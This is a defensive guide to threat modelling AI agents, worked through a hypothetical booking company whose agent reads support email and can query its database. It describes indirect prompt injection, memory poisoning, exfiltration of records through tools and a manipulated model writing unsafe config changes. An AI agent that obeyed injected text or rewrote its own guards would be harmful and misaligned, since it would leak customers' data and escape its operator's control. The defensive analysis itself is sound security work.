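# Threat modelling and risk assessment for AI systems: method, documentation and skills

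## What does an AI threat modeller do?

An AI threat modeller works out what could go wrong with an AI system, how bad it would be and what the organisation should do about it, preferably before the system goes live. For example, a small online booking company might have an AI agent that reads customers' support email and can query the company's production database. A customer might hide instructions in an attachment and get the agent to send out other customers' records. The agent might also cancel the wrong bookings without any attack. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) analyses both possibilities for a business run by a single developer.

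Threat modelling is the structured analysis of a system's design to find what could go wrong and what to do about it. Risk assessment means judging how likely each harmful outcome is and how much damage it would do. For example, a threat modeller might find that text in a support email could make an AI agent send out customer records. They would then judge this to be likely, because nothing limits whom the agent can write to, and serious, because the records are personal data. Developers need the risk assessment to decide which threats to address first, and nobody can assess a risk until someone has described how the harm could happen.

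The official definitions of threat modelling and risk assessment overlap. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and defence sides of a system. It defines *risk assessment* as identifying, estimating and prioritising risks, which includes threat analysis. Job titles don't strictly separate the two either, and in practice the same person usually does both. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) cautions that the results of risk assessments are often not precise measurements and depend on the data and on the skill of the people involved.

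### The four questions

Much of modern threat modelling follows four questions usually credited to Adam Shostack, a security consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024), Shostack says the wording came from years of revision between 2006 and 2014, and acknowledges earlier work by many Microsoft employees.

A team answers "What are we working on?" by producing a shared picture of the system. This is often a data flow diagram, which shows the system's processes, data stores and external parties and the data that moves between them, though Shostack also accepts a whiteboard sketch. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because it keeps attention on the current work. Asking what a team is building would encourage it to analyse everything, including finished parts that are hard to change.

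That advice needs some care with AI agents. A developer who adds an email plugin is, strictly, working only on the plugin, but the danger comes from joining it to an agent that already has database access. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* reports that many teams find AI systems more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their obvious boundaries. Shostack recognises the problem but warns that widening the view of a system yields a smaller share of findings that the team can act on. A reasonable compromise is to limit the analysis to the change under way but follow its data wherever the agent can take it.

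The team lists threats by answering the next question, "What can go wrong?" Shostack words it plainly so that people without security training can answer it and teams do not spend meetings arguing about what counts as a threat. Teams that want more structure can use a checklist such as STRIDE, which sorts threats into six categories.

The team answers "What are we going to do about it?" by making a decision on each threat. It can reduce the risk, remove it, accept it or transfer it to someone else, and it adds any resulting work to its ordinary task list. Sometimes the team decides to drop a feature. Shostack gives the example of a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents, which the company would have to protect for ever but would never use again.

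The question "Did we do a good job?" began as a mechanical check of whether a diagram existed, whether the team had found threats and filed tickets, and whether anyone had fixed the problems. Shostack later widened it to cover whether the work was effective and efficient, and to include evidence that arrives much later, such as fewer or milder findings from penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in). In *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, Braiterman, Shostack and colleagues instead ask whether the job was "good enough". Shostack thinks this wording helps organisations that are just starting, but that it draws attention away from the long run because "good enough" is hard to define.

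### How an AI agent works

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Developers build the rest of an AI system around it.

When a support email reaches the booking company, ordinary software assembles one long text for the model. The text normally begins with the system prompt, the developer's standing description of the job and how to do it. The software may then look up and add relevant documents or records, a step called retrieval. It may also add notes it saved from earlier conversations, which make up the agent's memory. The email comes last, and the model continues the text from there.

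The continuation can be a reply to the customer or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run some function, such as a database query. The surrounding software runs the query, adds the result to the text and returns it all to the model, which continues again. A language model whose output triggers actions in this way is an AI agent. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes the same loop and how hostile text that enters at any turn can redirect the actions that follow.

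Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a model reads, so that it follows them instead of its user's or developer's. In a direct injection, the attacker is the system's user and types the instructions into the chat window. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants them in something the system will process later, such as a web page or an attachment. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a phishing email whose hidden prompt causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware without any employee clicking on anything.

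Security specialists sort the resulting harms by the property that fails:

- **Confidentiality** fails when information reaches people who should not have it. The booking company's customer records leak.
- **Integrity** fails when data or actions stop being correct or authorised. Someone, or the agent, corrupts the bookings.
- **Availability** fails when a system does not work when people need it. In the deployment that Van hamme and colleagues describe, the website and the payment process share the agent's database, so one enormous query from the agent can take down both.

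For generative AI, NIST adds misuse, in which an attacker gets around the owner's restrictions and uses the system to do harm elsewhere. For example, an agent may draft scam messages for an attacker without any damage to its owner's data.

### What AI changes

The biggest change is that instructions and data share one channel. NIST traces many of the vulnerabilities in language-model applications to this and compares it with the flaw behind SQL injection, an old attack in which somebody types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers the comparison dangerous because SQL injection has a real fix. Programmers can write queries with marked slots for outside input, and the database will never treat the contents of a slot as a command.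 A language model has no such slots and only predicts the next token, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

Both can be right, since two attacks can exploit the same kind of flaw even if only one has a fix. But a threat modeller who takes the analogy too far will list a filter as the fix for prompt injection and stop there. It is safer to assume that some hostile instructions will get through and to focus on what the agent could do next. David C describes the worst case as equivalent to giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools, which for the booking company include the database.

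AI systems also behave differently from one run to the next. The same email can lead to a sensible reply one time and a strange tool call the next, so one clean test proves little, and the analyst has to consider a range of behaviour. Microsoft notes that a one-in-a-million behaviour may turn up thousands of times a day in a global service. At a hundred emails a day, the booking company would wait about 27 years on average for such an event. That is some reassurance about accidents but almost none about attacks, because an attacker chooses what to send and can keep rewording a message until one version works.

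Harm can also occur without an attacker. In one scenario from Van hamme and colleagues, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition that the bookings be unpaid, so the command also cancels old bookings that customers had paid for. Customers receive false notices, the payment software attempts refunds and the revenue report is wrong.

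*MATRA* presents high-impact harm of this sort as a qualitatively new category of risk, which seems a little strong. NIST was already listing human and machine errors alongside deliberate attacks in 2012, and tired developers could always forget a condition. But this agent runs its own commands without asking anyone to confirm them, so an ordinary request can do as much damage as a serious break-in. Whether or not the category is new, an analyst should examine accidents as carefully as attacks. Accidents include human mistakes, such as Microsoft's example of people who accept a wrong answer because the system gives them no easy way to notice the error.

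### What stays the same

Most of an AI system is ordinary software. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied a real system at a small company that takes in customers' emails and produces market reports. Only three of its ten processes used a language model. The other seven, along with seven data stores, need the same protection they would have needed ten years ago.

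Encryption, patching and secure coding therefore apply to AI systems without change. So does care with third-party components, because AI is software and, as NIST observes, inherits the weaknesses of the software supply chain. If the booking company keeps its database password in a plain file that the agent can open, it has a common security problem with a known fix. The principle of least privilege, giving each component only the access it needs, still applies and matters more. A read-only database account cannot be used to change a booking, whatever the model outputs and whether the bad command came from an attacker or a mistake.

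Official advice is similar. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), with international partners, asks for strict privilege controls, continuous monitoring, strong identity management and human oversight, in line with existing security frameworks. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* likewise combines least privilege and logging with measures specific to AI, such as explicitly separating instructions from data. A threat modeller who understands prompt injection but knows little about database permissions would miss much of what can go wrong at the booking company.

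### Two jobs with one name, and two neighbouring jobs

The work described so far concerns a particular deployed system, including the agent, its tools and the business that uses it. Tests of the model alone cannot replace this work. Van hamme and colleagues argue that a model's failure causes harm only once it has passed through the application to whatever is connected to it. A model's vulnerability to injected instructions is a nuisance in a chat window with no tools but a serious liability when the model is connected to a customer database.

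Companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier models, use the title for a different job. Their threat modellers work out what severe harms a model's capabilities could make possible, whoever deploys it. For example, the model might help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, or people might lose control of it. OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* is an advertisement for this kind of post. Both jobs need similar habits of mind, but an analyst at the booking company begins with an architecture diagram and a list of things the owner wants to protect, while an analyst at a frontier developer begins with what the model can do and scenarios for how that might lead to catastrophe. Someone who is good at one job may not be good at the other. From here on, this report is mainly about the architectural job.

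People also confuse threat modelling with red teaming, which means attacking a system to test it. A red team needs a system to attack, while a threat modeller can start from a sketch, before anyone has written code, when changes are still easy to make. A threat model may include attack routes that would fail in practice, and a successful red-team attack is strong evidence that a route works. An unsuccessful attack is weaker evidence that it doesn't, particularly if the system's behaviour varies between runs. The red team can use the threat model to decide what to attack, and the threat modeller can use the red team's results to find what the threat model missed.

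Auditing starts from a set of requirements and checks whether the organisation meets them. A common part is control assessment, which NIST defines as checking that controls (measures that make a harm less likely or less damaging) are set up correctly, work as intended and produce the desired outcome. Suppose the booking company's threat modeller recommends a read-only database account for the agent. A red teamer would send the agent hostile emails to try to get a booking changed, while an auditor would ask to see the account's permissions and the record of who approved them. If nobody had thought of the agent as a way into the database, the auditor might have no requirement about those permissions to check, and the company could pass the audit.

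## How is an AI system's architecture mapped?

A threat modeller maps an architecture by identifying the system's parts, what passes between them and who controls each one. The booking company is a good worked example because Van hamme and colleagues specify its set-up in detail. The company is hypothetical, but they built it from the documented features and default settings of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers.

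The company's only developer runs OpenClaw on a personal workstation and uses the messaging app Telegram to give it tasks, such as checking the latest sign-ups or finding out why a customer is getting errors. An email plugin lets the agent read and answer support messages. The agent can also run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), read and change files, operate a web browser and search a long-term memory. The language model is Anthropic's Claude, which OpenClaw reaches over the internet.

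### Setting the scope

The analyst first decides where the system ends. OpenClaw alone would be too narrow a scope, because the agent can change the production database, which the website, a background worker that processes payments and a reporting dashboard all depend on. If the diagram left out the payment worker, it wouldn't show how a bad database command leads to mistaken refunds. The worker's inner workings can stay out of scope, since one box with the right arrows shows the connection.

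Developers still need to map their own system when the software's maker has published a threat model. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* lists five trust boundaries and six data flows, but it covers the product and cannot include the booking company's database. The product's security guidance also assumes a single trusted operator. OpenClaw usually closes reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a policy, login or sandbox. At the booking company, the sandbox is off and the agent runs commands without asking. A customer's hidden instructions might therefore not need to get past anything else, and the developer is responsible for that risk.

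### Documents, code and interviews

Van hamme and colleagues start from architecture documents, source code, deployment settings and any existing security documents. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security consultancy NCC Group, adds the model's initial prompt, the format of its inputs, the settings that control randomness, and the systems that feed it or use its output.

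The deployment settings deserve as much attention as the code. Two companies can install the same version of OpenClaw and have very different systems, because one setting determines whether shell commands run in isolation or directly on the developer's computer.

Interviews supply details that design documents leave out. Microsoft advises teams to study the system as it really operates, because these documents tend to simplify it. An interviewer can ask an engineer to follow a single support email from arrival to reply, with the logs open, and can also ask what they switched off to get the system working. nccdavid recommends access to an expert on the system because some attacks are so hard to carry out that discussing them with the architect takes less effort than attempting them.

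### Drawing the data flow diagram

A data flow diagram has four kinds of element:

| Element | What it represents | At the booking company |
|---|---|---|
| External entity | A person or system outside the scope that sends or receives data | Customers, the developer, Anthropic |
| Process | Software that does something with data | OpenClaw's gateway, the payment worker |
| Data store | A place where data stays | The production database, the agent's memory |
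| Data flow | Data moving between two of the other elements | The text of a support email, a database command |

In the diagram by Van hamme and colleagues, a central process called the gateway handles all traffic between the messaging channels, the model provider and the tool engine, which runs shell commands and file operations. Telegram and email each have arrows in both directions because the gateway receives and sends messages.

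The agent reaches the database by running PostgreSQL's ordinary command-line program through the shell, rather than through a special connection, so the database arrow should start at the tool engine. Every arrow needs a specific label, such as "customer email text" or "database command", because "data" is too vague to help someone looking for threats.

### What an AI system needs shown

An architecture diagram should include prompt assembly, the step that builds the model's input, as a separate process with an arrow for each source of text. The arrows show that the developer's instructions and a stranger's email end up in the same input. A single box labelled "AI" would hide this and most of the other important details. Microsoft treats prompt assembly as a separate security boundary.

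If the agent uses retrieval, the diagram should show the document collection it searches and who can add to that collection. *SoK* (2026) explains that the software picks the passages closest to a query, so anyone who can add a document may get text to the model.

The diagram should have arrows both into and out of the agent's memory. In the design that *MemLineage* (2026) analyses, the surrounding software saves entries when the user asks, the agent saves others it decides are worth keeping, and a later search brings some of them back into a prompt. A hostile email on Monday could therefore affect a conversation on Friday. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between the current conversation, stores that last for one session, and stores that persist. Each should have its own symbol because an attacker's text would survive for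 a different length of time in each.

For each tool, the analyst records where it runs, which account it uses and what it can reach. A tool's name is a poor guide to what it can reach. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* warns that blocking the file-writing tools does not make an agent read-only if it can still use the shell, because shell commands can change files. The diagram also needs an arrow from each tool back to the model. According to the survey, tool results are the least trustworthy text in the model's input, yet they usually enter it with no mark of how far to trust them. If another company operates a tool, it belongs on the diagram as an external entity. *ToolMinimize* (2026) notes that such operators have their own data policies and that one user request may trigger 5 to 20 tool calls.

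The model provider, Anthropic, is another external entity, and the arrow to it carries customers' emails and database query results. A company that trains or fine-tunes its own model (trains it further on a smaller set of examples) needs a much more detailed diagram. A chart in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, from a security guide by Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), shows data, algorithms, staff and computing power feeding into training, fine-tuning and evaluation. These produce the model weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour), which the company then deploys. The diagram should show who can write to the training data. In nccdavid's example, an intruder could add examples to a badly protected cloud storage folder and change how the model later behaves. If users' ratings feed back into training, they need an arrow too.

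A human approval point belongs on the diagram only if software enforces it. The diagram should also note what the person sees, because that may differ from what the agent does. *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* (Brauchler, 2025) gives the example of a user who approves a friend request while the agent transfers funds. The booking company has no approval point to draw.

Logs are also data stores, which is easy to forget because people think of them as a safety measure. OpenClaw saves session transcripts as files that any program with disk access can read, and at the booking company those transcripts would contain customers' emails.

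### Marking the trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a line where data or commands pass between parts of a system trusted to different degrees. Researchers draw these lines in different places. *ToolMinimize* treats the step from user to agent as trusted, because the user has chosen to use the agent, and the step from agent to tool as semi-trusted. This works for the developer's Telegram orders but not for support emails, which enter on the same side but come from strangers. *Silent Egress* (2026) puts the boundary where the prompt is assembled, which suits the booking company better.

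However, drawing this boundary on a diagram does not enforce it, and some hostile instructions will get past it. The booking company therefore needs another boundary where the model's output turns into an action, because ordinary software can still block the action there.

For any model component, the analyst should ask two questions: whose text reaches it, and with whose authority does its output act?

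An AI model usually receives text from more people than are allowed to use it. OpenClaw's guidance distinguishes between who can trigger the agent and what text the agent sees. A list of approved senders restricts who can trigger it, but web pages, attachments and quoted messages can still bring in other people's words. At the booking company, the text comes from the developer, any customer who sends an email and anyone who wrote a web page that the agent opens. If the booking form has a box for special requests, customers' text can also reach the model through the database.

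The agent acts almost entirely with the developer's authority. Shell commands run on the developer's workstation, the database accepts the developer's stored password and replies go out on the developer's behalf. A customer's message can therefore trigger actions that the customer has no right to take. Security specialists call a program tricked into misusing its authority a confused deputy. OpenClaw's own advice is to assume that everyone who can message an agent shares all of its permissions.

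Brauchler suggests working through the combinations in a table. The analyst lists the sources of text along one side and the places where the model's output can go along the other, then writes in each cell what an attacker who controlled that source could do. The table for the booking company would be nearly full, because one agent reads everything and can use every tool. If a separate agent without database access read the email, many cells would be empty.

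### Should the model count as a threat actor?

In NCC Group's advice, nccdavid argues that architects should treat language models as potential threat actors and deny them access to anything they would not give an attacker, because people who can get text to a model can usually influence it and nobody can rely on a model to restrict its own behaviour. Brauchler suggests replacing each model in the design with a threat actor and working out what would happen. For more precision, the analyst can replace only the models that receive untrusted data. Brauchler's rule is to trust a model exactly as much as its least trusted input.

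If a malicious customer replaced the booking company's agent, they would have a command line on the developer's workstation, the production database password and the company's email account. No sensible developer would allow that. The exercise lets the analyst see the problem quickly, without knowing any particular injection technique or how well the latest model resists one.

Taken literally, though, the advice would make the agent nearly useless, because it could not tell a customer the time of a booking without seeing the booking. nccdavid accepts that a model with no access to data or actions has limited uses, and recommends restricting the model to what the end user may access. An agent answering a customer could then look up only that customer's bookings. This rule is reasonable for customer support, but the developer's own instructions need wider access, so the company would need two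 agents or permissions that change with the input.

Memory makes Brauchler's rule harder to apply. Suppose the agent saves a note while reading a customer's email, then retrieves it a week later in a conversation with only the developer. The conversation looks trustworthy but contains the customer's text. An analyst can apply the rule only if the system records where each memory entry came from. *MemLineage* describes a system that signs every entry with the cryptographic key of whoever wrote it.

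Examining only models exposed to untrusted data would also miss some accidents. An agent that reads only the developer's messages can still write a command that cancels the wrong bookings. nccdavid's original advice to treat every model as a threat actor handles this case better. In one of its examples, a model decides when to stop a factory's production for safety. The architects keep the model but add ordinary checks that stop the machines under known dangerous conditions, whatever the model outputs. For agents that can change important data, the broader advice seems safer.

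An analyst should record the rule that enforces each trust boundary, and whether it lists what is allowed or what is forbidden, because a boundary in the right place can still be badly enforced. *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an advisory in the OSV vulnerability database, describes this problem in a tool that lets the agent change OpenClaw's settings. The developers had put a trust boundary between the model and the operator, and enforced it with a hand-written list of settings that the model could not change. The list did not keep up as the software gained new settings, so a manipulated model could save unsafe changes, including some that affected command execution and the forwarding of credentials. OpenClaw's guidance now describes the opposite approach, in which the agent can change only a short list of permitted settings.

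### Listing the assets

Authors disagree about when to list assets. No Starch Press' *Practical AI Security* puts this step before mapping data flows, and *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) builds its whole method around assets. Van hamme and colleagues identify them from the finished diagram. It makes sense to list them at both stages. An early list keeps attention on what the owner cares about, and the diagram then shows assets the owner forgot, such as a file of passwords.

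Van hamme and colleagues find seven assets at the booking company:

| Asset | What it includes or why it matters |
|---|---|
| API credentials | Keys that let software use Claude and other outside services |
| Messaging accounts | The Telegram and email accounts through which the agent can send messages |
| Workspace files | Source code, deployment scripts and a settings file containing the database password |
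| Conversation history and memory | Past exchanges and saved notes that can influence later behaviour |
| The agent application | OpenClaw itself, including its security settings |
| Production database | The only authoritative record of customers, bookings and invoices |
| End users | Customers, whom an attacker could deceive with messages sent through the agent |

Listing people as an asset draws attention to harm that would otherwise be easy to miss. For example, someone who controlled the agent could write to customers through a channel they trust and ask for their passwords.

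The list is weaker on ordinary mistakes in the agent's replies. The agent could give a customer the wrong cancellation terms without changing the database, leaking credentials or disrupting the email account. Microsoft suggests treating users' trust in a system's output as an asset, and warns that teams often under-protect such abstract assets. The booking company could reasonably add the correctness of replies as an eighth asset.

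### Checking the diagram against the running system

The most important detail in this architecture is which of OpenClaw's tools run inside a container, an isolated environment that limits which files and network connections a program can reach. This detail is easy to draw wrongly. In the deployment that Van hamme and colleagues analyse, only the shell and file tools would run inside the container, while the messaging tool and the browser run directly on the developer's computer.

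A correct diagram therefore shows the container around the tool engine only, with the gateway, messaging tool and browser outside it. Even if the container's network access is cut off, the agent can still read customer records and email them to an attacker. A single box labelled "sandboxed" around the whole agent would mislead readers into thinking that cutting off this access keeps the records from leaving.

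A component's position on the map depends on the system's settings. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes an optional container for the browser, so the map has to show where the browser runs in the actual installation. One sandbox mode isolates group chats but leaves the operator's main conversation on the host computer, so the same shell tool runs inside or outside the container depending on the conversation.

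OpenClaw's own documents could also mislead a careful reader. The diagram in its published threat model includes the label "Docker sandbox (default)" (Docker is a common container program), but both *Sandboxing* and OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* state that sandboxing is off by default. The label may only mean that Docker is the default type of sandbox when sandboxing is on. An analyst who copied the diagram could still credit the booking company with a protection it does not have. The analyst can check by running `openclaw sandbox explain`, which prints the settings in force. A second command, `openclaw security audit`, flags risky settings.

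The diagram changes again if the developer switches the sandbox on. By default the container has no network connection and uses a separate folder instead of the agent's normal workspace, so a database program inside it normally could not connect to the database server or read the file with the password. Van hamme and colleagues assume that the database stays reachable, because the agent needs it. The developer would therefore have to open a route to it, and a careless choice could undo much of the sandbox's benefit. Full network access, for example, would let shell commands reach the database and also send its contents anywhere on the internet.

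The analyst can check the finished diagram with a few harmless tests. They can send a support email containing an unusual phrase, then search the logs, memory and transcripts for it. They can also try to reach an outside test address from inside the container, and query the database for the permissions of the agent's account. If a result doesn't match the diagram, the diagram needs correcting. The tests are worth repeating whenever the developer adds a plugin or changes a setting.

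## How are threats found in the architecture?

An analyst can search the finished diagram for threats from several starting points. STRIDE is a set of six questions to ask about each element. Threat catalogues list attacks that people have already seen or demonstrated. MAESTRO divides an agent into layers of technology, and MATRA starts with the harms the owner fears and works backwards to their causes. We can see how they differ by looking at one flow at the booking company, a customer's support email entering the agent.

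### STRIDE

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE at Microsoft in 1999. The name is an acronym for six kinds of threat, and the analyst turns each one into a question.

| Category | Question | What it could mean for the support email |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Can someone pretend to be someone else? | A stranger forges a customer's address and asks for the details of that customer's booking |
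| Tampering | Can someone change data or code without permission? | Hidden instructions make the agent alter a booking |
| Repudiation | Can someone deny an action because no record proves it? | A booking disappears and the logs don't show who cancelled it |
| Information disclosure | Can information reach someone who should not have it? | The agent sends out other customers' records |
| Denial of service | Can someone make the system slow or unavailable? | The email sets off an enormous database query |
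| Elevation of privilege | Can someone do things they have no right to do? | The customer's text runs commands with the developer's authority |

Not every question applies to every element. Teams commonly ask all six about a process, but only three about a data flow (tampering, information disclosure and denial of service), because a stream of data cannot impersonate anyone. They ask the same three about a data store, plus repudiation if it holds logs. They ask about spoofing and repudiation for an external entity, such as the customer.

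At the booking company, the analyst would therefore ask whether the customer is who they claim to be, whether anyone could read or alter the email on its way, and who could read or alter the transcript afterwards. The analyst would ask all six questions about both the gateway and the tool engine. This is slow, but it makes an analyst who is preoccupied with prompt injection also consider simpler attacks that need no injection, such as a stranger forging a customer's address and asking for a booking reference.

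### Where AI threats fit badly

Prompt injection has no obvious place among the six categories. Suppose a real customer sends an email with hidden instructions. Nobody has forged the sender or altered the message in transit, and the customer was allowed to write to the company. An analyst could call the attack tampering, because it changes what the agent does, or elevation of privilege, because the customer gains the developer's authority. It could also be called spoofing, because the text is made to look like the developer's instructions. All three are defensible, and the injection could then cause any of the other harms in the table.

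The usual protections for a data flow can also mislead a team into marking it as safe. Encryption stops outsiders from reading or altering the email in transit, but the danger is in what the legitimate sender wrote, which encryption leaves unchanged.

Accidents fit STRIDE even less well, because its questions are about what an attacker could do. If the agent writes a bad command and cancels the wrong bookings, the result looks like tampering, but nobody attacked the system and the agent had permission to change the data. A reply that gives the wrong cancellation terms fits none of the categories. An analyst who follows STRIDE's wording strictly could miss both problems.

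Going through elements one at a time also makes it harder to see attacks that unfold slowly, such as a hostile email that affects a later conversation through the agent's memory. Each step looks fairly harmless alone, so the analyst has to follow the text across the diagram to see the whole attack.

### STRIDE-AI and ASTRIDE

Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani published STRIDE-AI in 2021, extending STRIDE to machine learning systems and dealing with some of these problems. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) describes STRIDE-AI as asset-centric because the analyst starts from assets such as datasets and training environments instead of boxes on a diagram. The analyst asks how each asset could fail, then matches the failure to a STRIDE category.

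To make the match work, Mauri and Damiani restated the security properties behind STRIDE in terms of machine learning. For example, a model counts as available only if its outputs are useful. Someone who corrupts the training data until the model's answers are worthless has therefore caused a denial of service, even if the server keeps responding. These definitions help companies that train models, but the booking company rents Claude and trains nothing, so STRIDE-AI would add little to the analysis of its support email.

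ASTRIDE, which is also the name of an automated tool, is closer to the booking company's problem. Bandara and colleagues keep the six categories and add an "A" for attacks specific to AI agents. They give four main examples:

- **Prompt injection:** the email contains instructions that the agent follows.
- **Context poisoning:** the email plants false or hostile material in the agent's memory or in the text it is working from.
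- **Unsafe tool invocation:** the email leads the agent to use a tool in a harmful way, such as running a destructive database command.
- **Reasoning subversion:** the email steers the agent's reasoning towards a bad decision, perhaps by persuading it that a refund is already approved.

Bandara and colleagues are partly right to argue that traditional frameworks do not effectively capture such threats. A skilled analyst who asks about elevation of privilege at the point where software assembles the prompt should find the injection without the extra letter. Someone who has never heard of prompt injection probably wouldn't, so the letter is a useful reminder.

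The original six categories mostly describe what goes wrong, while the new category, "A", describes how an attacker causes it. The theft of customer records through a prompt injection in an email is therefore both an agent-specific attack and information disclosure. Teams can avoid counting it twice by recording the prompt injection as the cause and the disclosure as the effect.

### MITRE ATLAS

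An analyst who does not know which attacks to look for can consult ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It follows the format of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions. In ATLAS, a *tactic* is a goal the attacker has at one stage of an attack, such as getting in or getting data out, and a *technique* is a method of achieving it. The catalogue also contains mitigations, linked to the techniques they counter, and case studies of attacks.

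ATLAS has grown quickly, so an analyst should note which version they used. A search from a year ago would have missed many of the attacks on agents. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), version 5.0.0 had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques (more specific versions of a technique), 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in September 2025. An independent summary titled *MITRE ATLAS* counts 16 tactics, 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques, 32 mitigations and 42 case studies in version 5.4.0. EC-Council, a cybersecurity training organisation, gives probably more recent figures of 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, since version 5.4.0 already had 140 techniques and sub-techniques combined.

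MITRE compiles the catalogue with outside help. The security company Zenity worked on the agent techniques added in September 2025, and users can submit case studies. MITRE (2026) has also used its Secure AI project to add threats, speed up the reporting of new incidents and write code for rehearsing attacks, starting with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots.

Since version 5.0.0, ATLAS has labelled each technique by the evidence behind it. "Feasible" means that researchers have shown it to work in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means that someone has shown it to work against a realistic system, for example in a red-team exercise, and "realized" means that a real attacker has used it. The labels help an analyst distinguish techniques shown only in the laboratory from those used in real attacks. They don't show how likely an attack on a particular company is, and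 criminals can quickly adopt a laboratory technique that needs few resources.

For the support email, the analyst would pick out indirect prompt injection, poisoning of the agent's context and exfiltration (moving data out without permission) through the agent's tools. The analyst can start from MITRE's (2026) investigation of OpenClaw. MITRE's team matched the agent's behaviour to ATLAS techniques, drew the resulting attack flows and looked for chokepoints, meaning techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking a chokepoint may stop several attacks at once.

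### The OWASP lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes much shorter lists. Its current *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, released in August 2026, covers applications built on large language models (OWASP, 2026). Nearly every entry has some bearing on the booking company's email.

| Rank in 2026 (2025) | Risk | What it could mean for the support email |
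|---|---|---|
| 1 (1) | Prompt injection | Hidden text in an attachment redirects the agent |
| 2 (2) | Sensitive information disclosure | A reply includes another customer's records |
| 3 (6) | Excessive agency | The agent can change the whole database when it only needs to look up one booking |
| 4 (3) | Supply chain | The email plugin, which a third party wrote, contains malicious code |
| 5 (4) | Data and model poisoning | The company later trains a model on emails that an attacker has filled with false examples |
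| 6 (10) | Unbounded consumption | One message starts a long chain of paid model calls |
| 7 (9) | Misinformation | The agent tells a customer the wrong cancellation terms |
| 8 (7) | Hidden context exposure | A reply reveals the system prompt or the descriptions of the agent's tools |
| 9 (8) | Vector and embedding weaknesses | An attacker's text keeps turning up when the agent searches for related material |
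| 10 (5) | Improper output handling | The developer's messaging app loads a link in which the agent has placed customer data |

OWASP's page for the list credits hundreds of experts and research on thousands of real incidents, but doesn't explain how OWASP combined the two. Two security companies that quote the full document, ReversingLabs and Invicti (*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, 2026), report that a vote among practitioners counts for 75% of the ranking and incident data for 25%. OWASP collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and, according to ReversingLabs, a database of harms from AI. It found 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. A September press release from OWASP (2026) confirms the general approach without giving the weights, quoting the list's founder, Steve Wilson, on testing the community's expertise against thousands of incidents.

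The vote and the incident counts differ on prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on raw incident counts. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to defend against injection, so few clean cases reach a public database. This is plausible, but the low count cannot confirm it, because the count would also be low if injection were rare. The count may also be low because vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in products, and so are likely to miss attacks on one small company's inbox.

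Misinformation shows the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data. Invicti attributes the gap to teams that still assume a person will read a wrong answer in a chat window, when the answer may now go straight into a tool. At the booking company, a wrong answer about which bookings are unpaid could become a database command within seconds.

The ranking is a poor way to decide which threats to ignore. Improper output handling fell to last place, but it now includes apps that automatically load links in a model's output, one way customer records could leave the booking company. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, says it fell because the risks above it became more urgent, not because output handling became safe.

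OWASP has a separate *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. OWASP (2025) released it in December 2025 after more than a year of work, with input from over 100 contributors. The ten entries are:

- hijacking of an agent's goal
- misuse of tools
- abuse of identity and privileges
- supply-chain weaknesses
- unexpected code execution
- poisoning of memory and context
- insecure communication between agents
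- cascading failures
- exploitation of people's trust in agents
- rogue agents

According to Invicti, the language-model list treats the model as a component of an application, while the agent list treats it as something that acts, with tools and memory. The booking company needs both lists. It can leave out the entry on communication between agents because it has only one agent, but most of the other entries could apply to a single support email.

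The catalogues save an analyst from having to invent every attack, but their entries are general, so the analyst has to connect each one to the diagram. No catalogue records, for example, that the booking company's payment worker reads the same database as the agent. The catalogues also lack attacks that nobody has yet described.

### MAESTRO

Ken Huang published MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome) in 2025 through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. To use it, the analyst divides an agent into seven layers, looks for threats in each, then looks for threats that cross between layers.

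| Layer | What belongs there | A threat from the support email |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Claude | The model follows a stranger's instructions |
| Data operations | The database and the agent's memory | The agent saves hostile text and retrieves it later |
| Agent framework | OpenClaw and its plugins | The gateway mixes the email with the developer's instructions |
| Deployment and infrastructure | The workstation and the optional container | A shell command reads the file with the database password |
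| Evaluation and observability | Logs, transcripts and monitoring | Nobody sees the hidden text when checking what happened |
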